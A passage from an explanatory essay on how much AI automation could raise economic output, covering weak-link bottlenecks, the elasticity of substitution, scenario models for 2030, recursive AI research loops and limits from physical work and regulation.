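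His answer to bottlenecks is that automation frees people to work on them. In the health service, if half of the people whose remote work AI takes over move to in-person work, the limit rises from 264 to 332 consultations. If all of them move, it rises to 400. Jones and Tonetti's 19 percent does not include this gain. Once everyone has moved, in-person work has grown from 66 to 100 hours, so freed labour can multiply the limit by at most about 1.5. To raise it further, the service needs robots or some way to cut the 15 minutes of in-person work that each consultation takes.

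### Three scenarios for 2030

Barnett considers what happens after AI has taken over all remote work, while Korinek and colleagues estimate how far it might get in the United States by the start of 2030, accounting for the slow movement of workers and capital. They set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5, so their model does not get large estimates from easy substitution.

Each of their three scenarios specifies how much work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, and how much each use cuts the cost. Shares of work here are shares of the work employers paid people to do before AI.

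| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost when AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gain in TFP | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in capital | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
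| Gain in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Each scenario's gain is relative to an economy without AI, which grows by 2 percent a year. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is an online version of the model in which readers can enter their own assumptions. It shows that American GDP in 2030, in 2025 prices, would be $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one.

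Hulten's theorem accounts for most of the productivity gain. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of work, labour receives 60 percent of income, and costs fall by 36 percent, which is 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying 0.12, 0.60 and 0.45 gives a gain of 0.032, or about 3 percent. AI's effect on research adds very little by 2030.

All three scenarios start from Korinek and colleagues' estimate that AI was involved in 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30 percent by 2030, which requires 21-fold growth in three and a half years, or about 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than that over the past year, so the scenario isn't absurd, but growing quickly from a small base is much easier than sustaining that growth until AI is involved in nearly a third of the country's work. Anthropic reports that some economists who read a draft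 considered this scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose expectations about AI imply a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In each scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because automation draws in capital. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who costs $50,000 a year with computers and software that cost $32,000. The clerk finds another job and produces $50,000 of something else. The economy still gets the office work, so GDP rises by $50,000. Of that, $18,000 is the saving from using AI, which counts as a gain in TFP. The other $32,000 pays for the extra capital. If that capital were taken from other uses instead of newly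 built, GDP would rise by only $18,000.

Productivity accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 8.3 percent gain in the substantial scenario, and extra capital accounts for more than 5. Higher unemployment reduces the gain by about half a point, because some displaced workers are still looking for jobs.

The gain therefore depends on how readily people supply more capital when it pays better. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price. If it grew by only 1 percent, the extreme scenario's gain in GDP would fall from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, the gain would be 43 percent. They chose a fairly high number because firms can build data centres in a year or two and raise the money worldwide. But the world as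 a whole can't borrow from abroad, so if every country automated at the same time, capital would probably be scarcer and the percentage gain in world product smaller.

The extreme scenario's 32 percent is well above Jones and Tonetti's 19 percent, even though AI does less of the economy's work in that scenario and does it only 55 percent more cheaply. Jones and Tonetti hold everything outside the improved tasks fixed, whereas in the extreme scenario the capital stock grows by more than half and displaced workers start moving to other jobs, so the rest of the economy expands too.

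However, workers can't move to other occupations quickly enough to avoid high unemployment. In the extreme scenario, 18 percent of workers from cognitive occupations are unemployed in 2030. Wages in those occupations are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. Total labour income hardly changes, so almost the entire gain in GDP goes to owners of capital. If wages in cognitive occupations adjusted at once, nearly everyone would have a job and GDP would be 37 percent higher than without AI. In this model, slow adjustment in the labour market reduces output much less than a shortage of capital would.

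### What the scenarios leave out by excluding robots

In the model, AI can be used only in cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers. These include management, sales and office jobs, but also nursing and teaching, which involve a lot of in-person work. In the extreme scenario, AI does 27 percent of all work on its own (90 percent of the 30 percent it is used for). That would be about four-fifths of the work Barnett counts as remote, although the two measures weight tasks differently. So without better robots, AI would have little computer-based work left to take over after 2030.

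Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, and they end their scenarios in 2030 largely for that reason. This is reasonable over three years, since even very good robots would take time to manufacture, but over ten years the omission could matter more than anything else in the model. A 34 percent rise in the wages of builders and cleaners would give companies a strong reason to automate that work, and the model doesn't let them do so. Robots could then remove the weak links that limit output in all three scenarios.

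Even without robots, the model implies that AI could in the long run multiply productivity by up to about 2.6. This assumes that AI makes all the work of cognitive occupations free and that the workers and capital it releases find other uses. Such a gain would be enough to double American output, but the estimate counts the in-person parts of nursing and teaching as work AI can do.

### Turning computing power into workers

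Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy that goes much further, with AI eventually automating every task. Investment in chips and research drives AI progress by increasing "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. Some of this compute is used to train AI systems and the rest to run them.

More training compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks. Suppose AI can do 10 percent of tasks today and would need a million times as much effective compute to do all of them. In the model, each tenfold increase in compute would then automate another 15 percent of tasks. If a thousandfold increase were enough, each tenfold increase would automate another 30 percent, so automation would happen much more suddenly. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and users of the model can choose the figure.

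The model calculates the number of "digital workers" on each automated task by dividing the computing power available to run AI on that task by the amount needed to match one person. Harder tasks need more. Digital and human workers produce output together with ordinary capital. Some of that output pays for more chips and research, which automates more tasks and raises output again.

With its default settings, the model projects that world output will grow by 23 percent in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about it. World output grew by about 3 percent in 2026. The projection is high mainly because the model calculates what a planner acting for everyone's benefit would invest, knowing that full automation is coming. Epoch AI reports that the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world product. This is worthwhile to the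 planner because full automation would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that Epoch AI estimates workers earn. The world invested far less, so the projection can't come true in 2027. Epoch AI says the model's predictions aren't its own forecasts, and the model has optional settings for investors who are uncertain about automation or who ignore the benefits of their research to others.

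Other assumptions in *GATE* also raise its projected growth. By default, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks immediately and without difficulty. A shortage of training data never slows AI down. Most important here, the model doesn't distinguish cognitive from physical tasks, so enough computing power automates plumbing as well as accounting. The model also omits some factors that would raise growth, namely productivity growth from sources other than AI and any speedup AI brings to research outside computing.

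The model does include weak links, with a default σ of about 0.6. In his review, the economist Ben Golub calls it a significant limitation that σ stays constant, because AI that assists experienced workers today may supervise or replace them later. He thinks many of the model's predictions could change if σ varied over time or across the economy.

Because σ is below one, automating only computer-based work has limited effects even in this model. If unlimited digital workers did a third of all tasks and every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks, output under the equations in *GATE* would rise by 95 percent with the existing capital stock and reach 2.8 times its original level once capital had caught up. That is close to Barnett's pessimistic case. The model's explosive growth comes later, when AI also takes over physical work.

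## The view that competence in research alone could be enough

AI that could do only computer-based work would leave jobs such as bricklaying and nursing as weak links. But some computer-based work is designing better AI, chips and robots, and an AI that did this well enough might remove the weak links itself. Such an AI would need only this one narrow competence at first, because its research would lead to AI and robots that could do the other work.

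The mathematician Irving J. Good suggested in 1966 that a machine much cleverer than people would be able to improve on its own design, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues recall in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

Doing research more cheaply wouldn't raise output much by itself. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of GDP on research, so by Hulten's theorem an AI that did all of it for free would save about 3.5 percent of output. Any larger gain has to come from what the research discovers.

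### When the research loop accelerates

Suppose an AI company hands all its software research to AI. A discovery that halves the computing power needed to run the AI lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next discovery of that size. If finding it takes less than twice as much research as the last one did, they find it faster. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

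The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes 12 months.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the first row, the waits between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Economists call such growth explosive, and the date at which it becomes infinite a singularity. Real progress would stop short of that, at a physical limit or at some step AI couldn't speed up.

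Ideas become harder to find much faster in the economy as a whole than in any of these rows. The estimates that Korinek and colleagues use imply that each doubling of the stock of productive ideas takes about seven times as much research as the one before. But doubling the stock only roughly doubles output per worker, and with it what the economy can spend on research. In their model, research therefore has to take a growing share of GDP to keep growth steady.

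AI research may be different. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for better software alone, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, and the loop with the best odds also needs the broadest competence, because people or machines must build and run the chip factories.

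### How research fields reinforce one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress and automation in one field make research in others more productive. In such a network, two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone may accelerate together.

Suppose a lasting 1 percent increase in research effort eventually makes software 0.7 percent more efficient and chips 0.5 percent more efficient. Software progress alone would slow down, since each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 1 percent to the AI workforce, which then improves software by only another 0.7 percent. Chip progress alone would slow down even more. But a gain in either field lets the company run more AI researchers in both, so each 1 percent added to the workforce leads to a further 1.2 percent, 0.7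 from software and 0.5 from chips, and progress accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues add a loop through the economy, in which better technology raises output and some of that output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years, with AI doing all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

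If that simulation is roughly right, AI could start with a very narrow range of skills. But the six-year figure depends on how much software progress comes from research effort alone, and past trends may exaggerate this because AI companies were also using far more computing power each year.

Davidson and colleagues also find that growth can explode despite weak links if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Automation has to keep spreading because, while people still do a fixed share of research, even an infinitely good AI can speed it up only by a limited amount.

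### Weak links inside research

The size of that limit comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) by Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the weak-link model). The paper models a laboratory with a fixed budget that it can shift towards whichever task is slowing it down. About two-thirds of research spending goes on labour and a third on everything else, including machines, materials and buildings.

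If σ is 0.5 and everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. This is higher than the 1.5 that the earlier formula gave for infinite productivity at a third of the economy's work, because here the money saved can move to other tasks. But AI can't replace a microscope or a particle accelerator. If AI became infinitely good at only half of the non-labour tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

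AI that also takes over researchers' own tasks can do much more. The next table gives the limit for infinitely productive machines.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that AI takes over | Fastest possible research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times today's speed |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

AI has to take over about half of researchers' tasks before a tenfold speed-up in research is possible. If automation stopped at half, the speed-up could be ninefold at most. If AI does 80 percent of the tasks, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as today's for research to speed up tenfold. Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, the maximum speed-up quadruples, which helps explain why growth can explode in Davidson and colleagues' model if automation keeps spreading.

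The choice of σ has some support. Benjamin Jones and a co-author estimated σ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a value of about 0.5 in the typical field, but they compared teams of people, not machines.

The limits should differ a lot between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so a superhuman AI might speed them up enormously. It would speed up drug development and particle physics much less, because they need experiments.

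Differences between fields create a second weak link, which Benjamin Jones calls a double bottleneck. Fast fields can't make up for the products the economy needs from slow ones, just as a perfect heart can't save a person from cancer. In Charles Jones and Tonetti's model, unlimited free software would raise American output by only about 2 percent. Rapid progress in software or mathematics would therefore add little to output until it improved other things too.

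### Chips as a weak link in AI research

AI research is mostly thinking and programming, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from early 2025, quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the work about five times faster. An AI doing this research would use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so it might not be worth running if its ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers.

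Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raise a similar objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think an explosion in software alone is about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input, and unlikely if experiments are essential too. Computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, as we would expect if experiments drive progress.

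In American manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett say that the same value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. If researchers' effort and computing power each account for half the cost of research, then under the constant-σ formula, even unlimited effort would speed research up only about fivefold with a fixed stock of chips. Nobody has a good estimate of σ in AI research, and if it is one or more, this limit does not exist.

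More chips would also raise the limit, and AI could help design and make them. But producing chips depends on many kinds of physical work, from refining chemicals to building power stations, so AI would need to be useful across much of industry before it could speed up the whole process.

### How much research adds to growth

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research matters less for growth than the heads of AI companies assume. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1988. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to private companies' research. Government-funded research is only about a quarter of the total, but its benefits probably spread more widely, so Erdil and Barnett attribute another 0.2 points to it. Together, private and government-funded research account for about a fifth of productivity growth. Around half of the growth came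 from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

They conclude that anyone with an AI that could do any job would gain most by using it for ordinary work. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on researchers, and they estimate that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output about five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research.

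Erdil and Barnett's figures may understate the contribution of research, because other companies copy a discovery without paying for it. They agree that this is plausible, but answer that productivity varies between countries and periods for many reasons besides research. They say that even if research caused all the growth in TFP, 1 percent more research would raise output by about 0.3 percent, half as much as 1 percent more labour.

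This still doesn't account for the fact that firms buy more equipment partly because research has made it worth buying. In Korinek and colleagues' model, TFP growth of 1 percent a year raises output per worker by 1.67 percent a year once investment has caught up. If we include this effect, research accounts for about 0.67 of the 1.9 points of productivity growth, or a third instead of a fifth. If research caused all TFP growth, it would account for 70 percent.

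Research doesn't need to be the most valuable use of AI to have a large effect. Erdil and Barnett themselves think that a technology used only to automate all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. If growth rose from 2 to 5 percent a year, output after about 24 years would be twice what it would otherwise have been.

### Whether an AI researcher could stay narrow

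Erdil and Barnett's better argument is that such a technology wouldn't be narrow, because an AI that could do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. They judged that abstract reasoning, which includes writing and programming, was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They found a similar pattern when they had the language model GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations. They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it takes over research completely.

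This argument is convincing for medicine, but AI research could be an exception. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, and their pay is so high that even an expensive AI could be worth using. The companies that would automate the job also know it better than any other job. Mistakes matter less in AI research than in electrical work, as long as quick experiments expose the bad ideas.

AI also doesn't have to do all of a researcher's job. By Benjamin Jones's figures, research could go several times faster while people still did half of their current tasks. AI might therefore speed up its own development well before it could replace a medical scientist or most other workers. The resulting systems would still have to learn those jobs before output rose much, so an AI competent only at research would bring broad competence sooner but wouldn't remove the need for it.

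### Why faster innovation adds so little by 2030

Davidson and colleagues simulate explosive growth, but Korinek and colleagues estimate that faster innovation adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, where AI raises GDP by 32 percent, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

The effect is small because, in the model, AI helps research only by making the whole economy richer. If research receives a fixed share of a GDP that is 32 percent larger, research also grows by 32 percent. That raises the growth rate of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to about 2.2 percent at most, and the extra ideas have only a few years to accumulate. If research stayed at the higher level, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger than otherwise, but this would take decades.

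Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound because new ideas don't automate further tasks in their model, which counts gains from AI improving itself only through the assumed savings per task. Because of these omissions, the model cannot produce explosive growth. Korinek also worked on the six-year simulation, so the two results differ because of what each model includes.

The model also doesn't allow AI to be better at research than at other work, which is the possibility that matters here. The table below applies the model's equation for ideas to a case in which research in every field suddenly and permanently speeds up.

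| Speed of research | Stock of ideas after ten years, compared with no speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1.32 times | 4% larger |
| 2.25 times | 15% larger |
| 9 times | 63% larger |
| 100 times | 3.6 times as large |

Output per worker would rise in roughly the same proportion if firms used the new ideas at once and investment kept up. Doubling it within ten years would require research throughout the economy to go about 17 times as fast, so a 17-fold speed-up in software alone wouldn't be enough. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that some of the new ideas would improve AI and robots, which would raise output by taking over more work.

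### Which steps of research AI does now

AI companies have automated their own research further than most fields have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025.

Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. In one test, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

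In another project, Claude agents designed the experiments themselves. They studied how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, measured by how much of a performance gap the strong model closes. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

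Choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to give up are still mostly human work. Anthropic tested Claude at 129 points deliberately chosen because a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude judged that, 64 percent of the time, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than researchers' judgement in general.

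Anthropic argues that human judgement needn't hold AI back much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be true, but Anthropic also expects people to become a bottleneck if they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluator METR, estimates how much this raised researchers' productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and σ between coding and their other work is 1, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If σ is 0.5, the gain is almost the same, but coding must have become 23 times faster and researchers must now spend only 17 percent of their time on it. Kwa doubts that coding has changed that much, so he concludes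 that σ is at least 0.5.

This is unusually direct evidence about weak links in AI research, and it suggests that they constrain research less than the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy would imply. That inference depends on the extra code being useful, but AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may now build tools they would not have bothered with before. After considering these problems, Kwa puts the gain in researchers' productivity at about 2.5 times, although others at METR disagree.

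AI progress as a whole has sped up less, because it also depends on chips. By one formula that Kwa uses, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up progress only 1.8 times, and they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed. Anthropic said in April that its own progress had sped up by much less than a factor of two. The computing power available for AI is tripling each year, which by the same formula multiplies total research effort by a further 1.6 a year.

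Outside AI companies, speeding up some steps of research hasn't clearly sped up discovery by as much. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a study of scientific papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 percent. Scientists who use AI may have been more productive to begin with, and three times as many papers don't necessarily contain three times as many discoveries.

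AI can also open up new topics. After AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins that nobody had been able to study in detail, researchers did more basic work on those proteins. Bazzichi and colleagues report that in drug research, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs and at companies whose experts can recognise its false leads. A company that uses AI to find more promising molecules still has to test them in cells, animals and people.

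## How large a share of work must be automated before output doubles

Faster research would raise output a lot only after AI had learned many other kinds of work. How many depends on whether the people and equipment it replaces move to the remaining work. With σ at 0.3, the weak-link formula implies that free cognitive work would raise American output by 19 percent if the people replaced did no other work, and by 78 percent if they and their equipment moved to the remaining work.

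### Moving freed workers to the remaining tasks

In the weak-link formula, AI makes tasks with a cost share of s free, and the amount of all other work stays the same. Output then grows to

Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its original level. Now suppose the workers and equipment that did the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. The remaining tasks used to have a share 1 − s of the economy's workers and equipment. Now they have all of them, which is 1/(1 − s) times as many. If twice as many workers with twice as much equipment do twice as much work, the amount of remaining work also becomes 1/(1 − s) times as large. Nothing else limits output, so output rises in the same proportion:

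Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

The last step combines the exponents using σ/(1 − σ) + 1 = 1/(1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti use the same exponent to describe past automation, in which workers concentrated on fewer tasks as machines took over the others.

The bakery with σ = 0.5 could sell 200 loaves a day if dough were free, and 400 if it also spent its old dough budget on a second oven and someone to tend it.

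The new formula assumes that AI makes the automated tasks nearly free, that the people it replaces can do the remaining tasks, and that the economy's total capital stays the same. The table shows what share of the economy's costs AI would have to take over, with and without workers moving to the remaining tasks. These shares are calculated from the two formulas and are not published forecasts.

| σ | To double output, nobody moves | To double output, everyone moves | Tenfold output, nobody moves | Tenfold output, everyone moves |
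|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 38% | 99.5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% | 90% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 16% | 54% | 44% |

Reallocation matters most when tasks are hard to substitute. At σ = 0.3 it cuts the share of work that must be automated to double output by more than half, while at 0.75 it makes only a small difference. It also makes that share less sensitive to σ, which is useful because nobody knows σ very well.

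As σ approaches zero, the economy has to combine tasks in fixed proportions, like one driver for each truck. If nobody moves, free work then adds nothing at all. If everyone moves, the exponent 1/(1 − σ) becomes 1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(1 − s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to describe how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. If half of the program's running time can't be shortened, the program can never run more than twice as fast. Applied to the economy, the law implies that if AI did half of all work for free, and workers and equipment could move to the other half, output would at least double, however hard it is to substitute one task for another.

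### When work isn't free and people don't move

AI must take over a larger share of work to double output if it only lowers the cost of each task than if it does the work for free. At σ = 0.5, an AI that cut the cost of each task by 90 percent would have to take over 43 percent of the economy's costs to double output, compared with 29 percent if the work were free. If it cut costs by 36 percent, as Korinek and colleagues assume in their middle scenario, output would rise by only 56 percent even if AI did every task in the economy. To double world output, current products would therefore have to save much more on each task as well as spread to more kinds of work.

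Some of the people AI replaces will retire, stay unemployed or take jobs where they produce little. If only half of the freed workers and equipment found an equally productive use, the share of work that must be automated to double output would rise from 29 to 36 percent at σ = 0.5, and from 38 to 50 percent at σ = 0.3.

Equipment is a bigger problem, because an accountant can learn to lay bricks but an accountant's desk is no use on a building site. Suppose workers can change jobs, but machines and buildings keep their current uses and their number stays the same. Workers receive 52.6 percent of world output, and for simplicity we can treat the rest as income from capital. At σ = 0.5, AI would then have to take over 78 percent of all paid work, measured by earnings, to double world output. At σ = 0.3, even taking over all paid work wouldn't be enough, because the shortage of machines and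 buildings would limit the gain in output to about 38 percent.

This limit is temporary if investors build more capital. Once capital has grown in proportion to output, the shares needed are the same as in the table's "everyone moves" columns, but they are shares of paid work instead of all costs. AI would have to take over 16 to 38 percent of the world's paid work to double output eventually. That work is worth about $11 trillion to $26 trillion at this year's wages.

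American jobs that people can do entirely from home account for 46 percent of all wages, so an AI that could do only those jobs could double American output in the long run at any σ in the table. This fits Barnett's pessimistic estimate. A tenfold increase would be much harder, because at σ = 0.5 AI would have to do 68 percent of paid work, including a lot of physical work.

### What studies of σ measure

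Economists who set σ at 0.5 often rely on Humlum's (2021) estimate of how easily firms substitute one production task for another. Humlum's paper, *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, uses Danish records that link workers, firms and industrial robots. When firms adopted robots, they produced more, laid off production workers and hired tech workers. The average firm's sales rose by 20 percent around the time it adopted robots, and its total wage bill rose by 8 percent, according to Heckman's (2023) lecture slides on the study.

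Those firms did spend more on other work after automating some of it, as the formula with reallocation assumes. But they probably took some of their extra sales from competitors, which doesn't add to the economy's output. In the study's model, the robots raised the firms' efficiency by only about 7 percent, so, as with the pandemic evidence, the estimated σ may not hold for much larger changes.

The economist Ariel Burstein and co-authors estimate that σ is above one between occupations in the United States. Their estimate can differ from Humlum's because it covers the whole economy, where customers can switch products. If programmers become cheap, people can buy more video games and fewer restaurant meals, but a furniture factory can't replace its carpenters with programmers. However, σ can't stay above one for unlimited changes, because then an economy with infinitely productive programmers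 could have infinite output without any farmers.

Other studies measure how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young, 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval, and an average of 0.3 from a review of many studies. These numbers should be higher than σ between tasks, because when wages rise a firm can also move whole tasks from workers to machines. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat them as upper limits and choose 0.3. Their reasoning is sound, but an upper limit of 0.5 or 0.7 is as consistent with a σ of 0.5 as with 0.3.

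Some studies of robots find much easier substitution, but they measure substitution between a robot and a person doing the same work, which the task model already assumes is perfect. They don't measure whether more of one task, such as welding, can make up for less of another, such as nursing. For example, Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, estimates that robots replace production workers more easily than other kinds of equipment do. In American production and transport jobs, a 10 percent fall in the cost of robots goes with a 1.2 percent fall in wages.

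Computers are probably the best evidence on very large price declines. Computing has become so much cheaper since the 1970s that, if σ were well above one, computers should by now account for a very large share of income. But their share of American business income rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is only one technology, but it is a good reason to think σ is below one when a kind of work becomes enormously cheaper. The evidence for any particular value, such as 0.3 or 0.5, is much weaker.

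Using a single σ for the whole economy is also a simplification. Firms make the easiest substitutions first, so σ could fall as AI's work becomes more plentiful. It could also rise over decades as firms redesign products to need less of whatever is scarce. How much output could grow therefore depends on which work stays scarce.

### Physical work

Tasks that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often harder to automate than tasks they find hard, such as algebra. This is called Moravec's paradox, and it suggests that physical work will stay scarce for longer than office work.

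Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power to automate as an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year. In this example, AI takes over all cognitive work after about 12 years and all physical work only after 92.

The 80-year gap depends mostly on the slow growth of computing power. If computing power tripled every year, as the amount available for AI is doing now, AI would take over physical work after about 17 years. Bara's estimate of the computing power needed for physical work is very rough. Robots also need motors, hands and batteries, which more computing power doesn't directly supply.

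In Bara's model, output can keep growing while people still do all the physical work. Because Bara sets σ to one, the share of spending that goes to physical work stays at half, so output grows by about 10 percent a year if computing power grows by about 20 percent. With σ below one, growth would slow as physical work became the limit.

### Regulated industries

In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado argued that AI, like the internet, could change everyday life without raising productivity much. Housing, energy, transport and health care make up a large part of the economy, and he thinks laws and permits hold them back more than a lack of technology does. For example, AI could speed up the design of a block of flats, but this wouldn't add any homes if the city refused permission to build it.

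Suppose rules prevent AI from doing any of the work in industries that account for 40 percent of costs, while AI does everything else for free. If the freed workers can join the regulated industries, output could rise more than sixfold at σ = 0.5. Dourado's argument is much stronger if the rules also keep workers out of those industries, for instance through medical licences or limits on building. Output could then rise only 2.5-fold at σ = 0.5, and by less than 50 percent at σ = 0.3.

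Governments can change their rules, and would have more reason to do so as everything else became cheap. But homeowners who block new building and professions that limit entry would also have more to lose, since the price of what they own or sell would be rising. So regulation may be more likely to delay output growth than to limit it permanently.

### Work that people want done by people

Customers sometimes pay for work because a person does it. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds wouldn't replace the Olympic final because, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, the value of sport depends on human struggle and achievement.

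In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) thinks this category is smaller than it looks. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. This is convincing where people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but less so for a kindergarten teacher or a priest, where the relationship is a large part of what people want.

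Thompson and colleagues point out that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. If AI can't do much of that work, it will be able to do a smaller share of the work people want as incomes rise, even if it never gets worse at anything. The cost shares in the table come from today's economy, so they may understate how broad AI's competence would have to be in a much richer one.

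### What sustained growth would need

Doubling output once is much easier than making it grow quickly forever. If AI did all but 5 percent of work for free and everyone moved to the remaining 5 percent, output would rise 400-fold at σ = 0.5. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people got better at the work AI couldn't do.

Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must keep expanding for output to grow without limit, or its price will rise without limit. Restrepo's possible examples are producing energy, feeding and housing people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests that this could include hospitality, literature, customer support and academic economics.

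In the weak-link formula, every task is a bottleneck, so growth eventually slows unless AI does everything. In Restrepo's model, AI has to do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work forever. For example, people would still want restaurants with human waiters, but the economy could grow a thousandfold without a thousand times as many waiters. If Restrepo is right, sustained growth requires much broader AI than doubling output does, but not AI that takes over every job.

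Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output in Restrepo's model grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does all scientific work, output grows faster still:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and computing power grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by 30 percent a year. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so growth doesn't become infinite. In Davidson and colleagues' model, better technology leads to more computing power, so growth can explode.

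Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will keep growing so easily. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also point out that rare minerals and other materials could limit growth even if AI did all the work. AI would then need to find ways around those shortages as well as do people's jobs.

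### What experts disagree about

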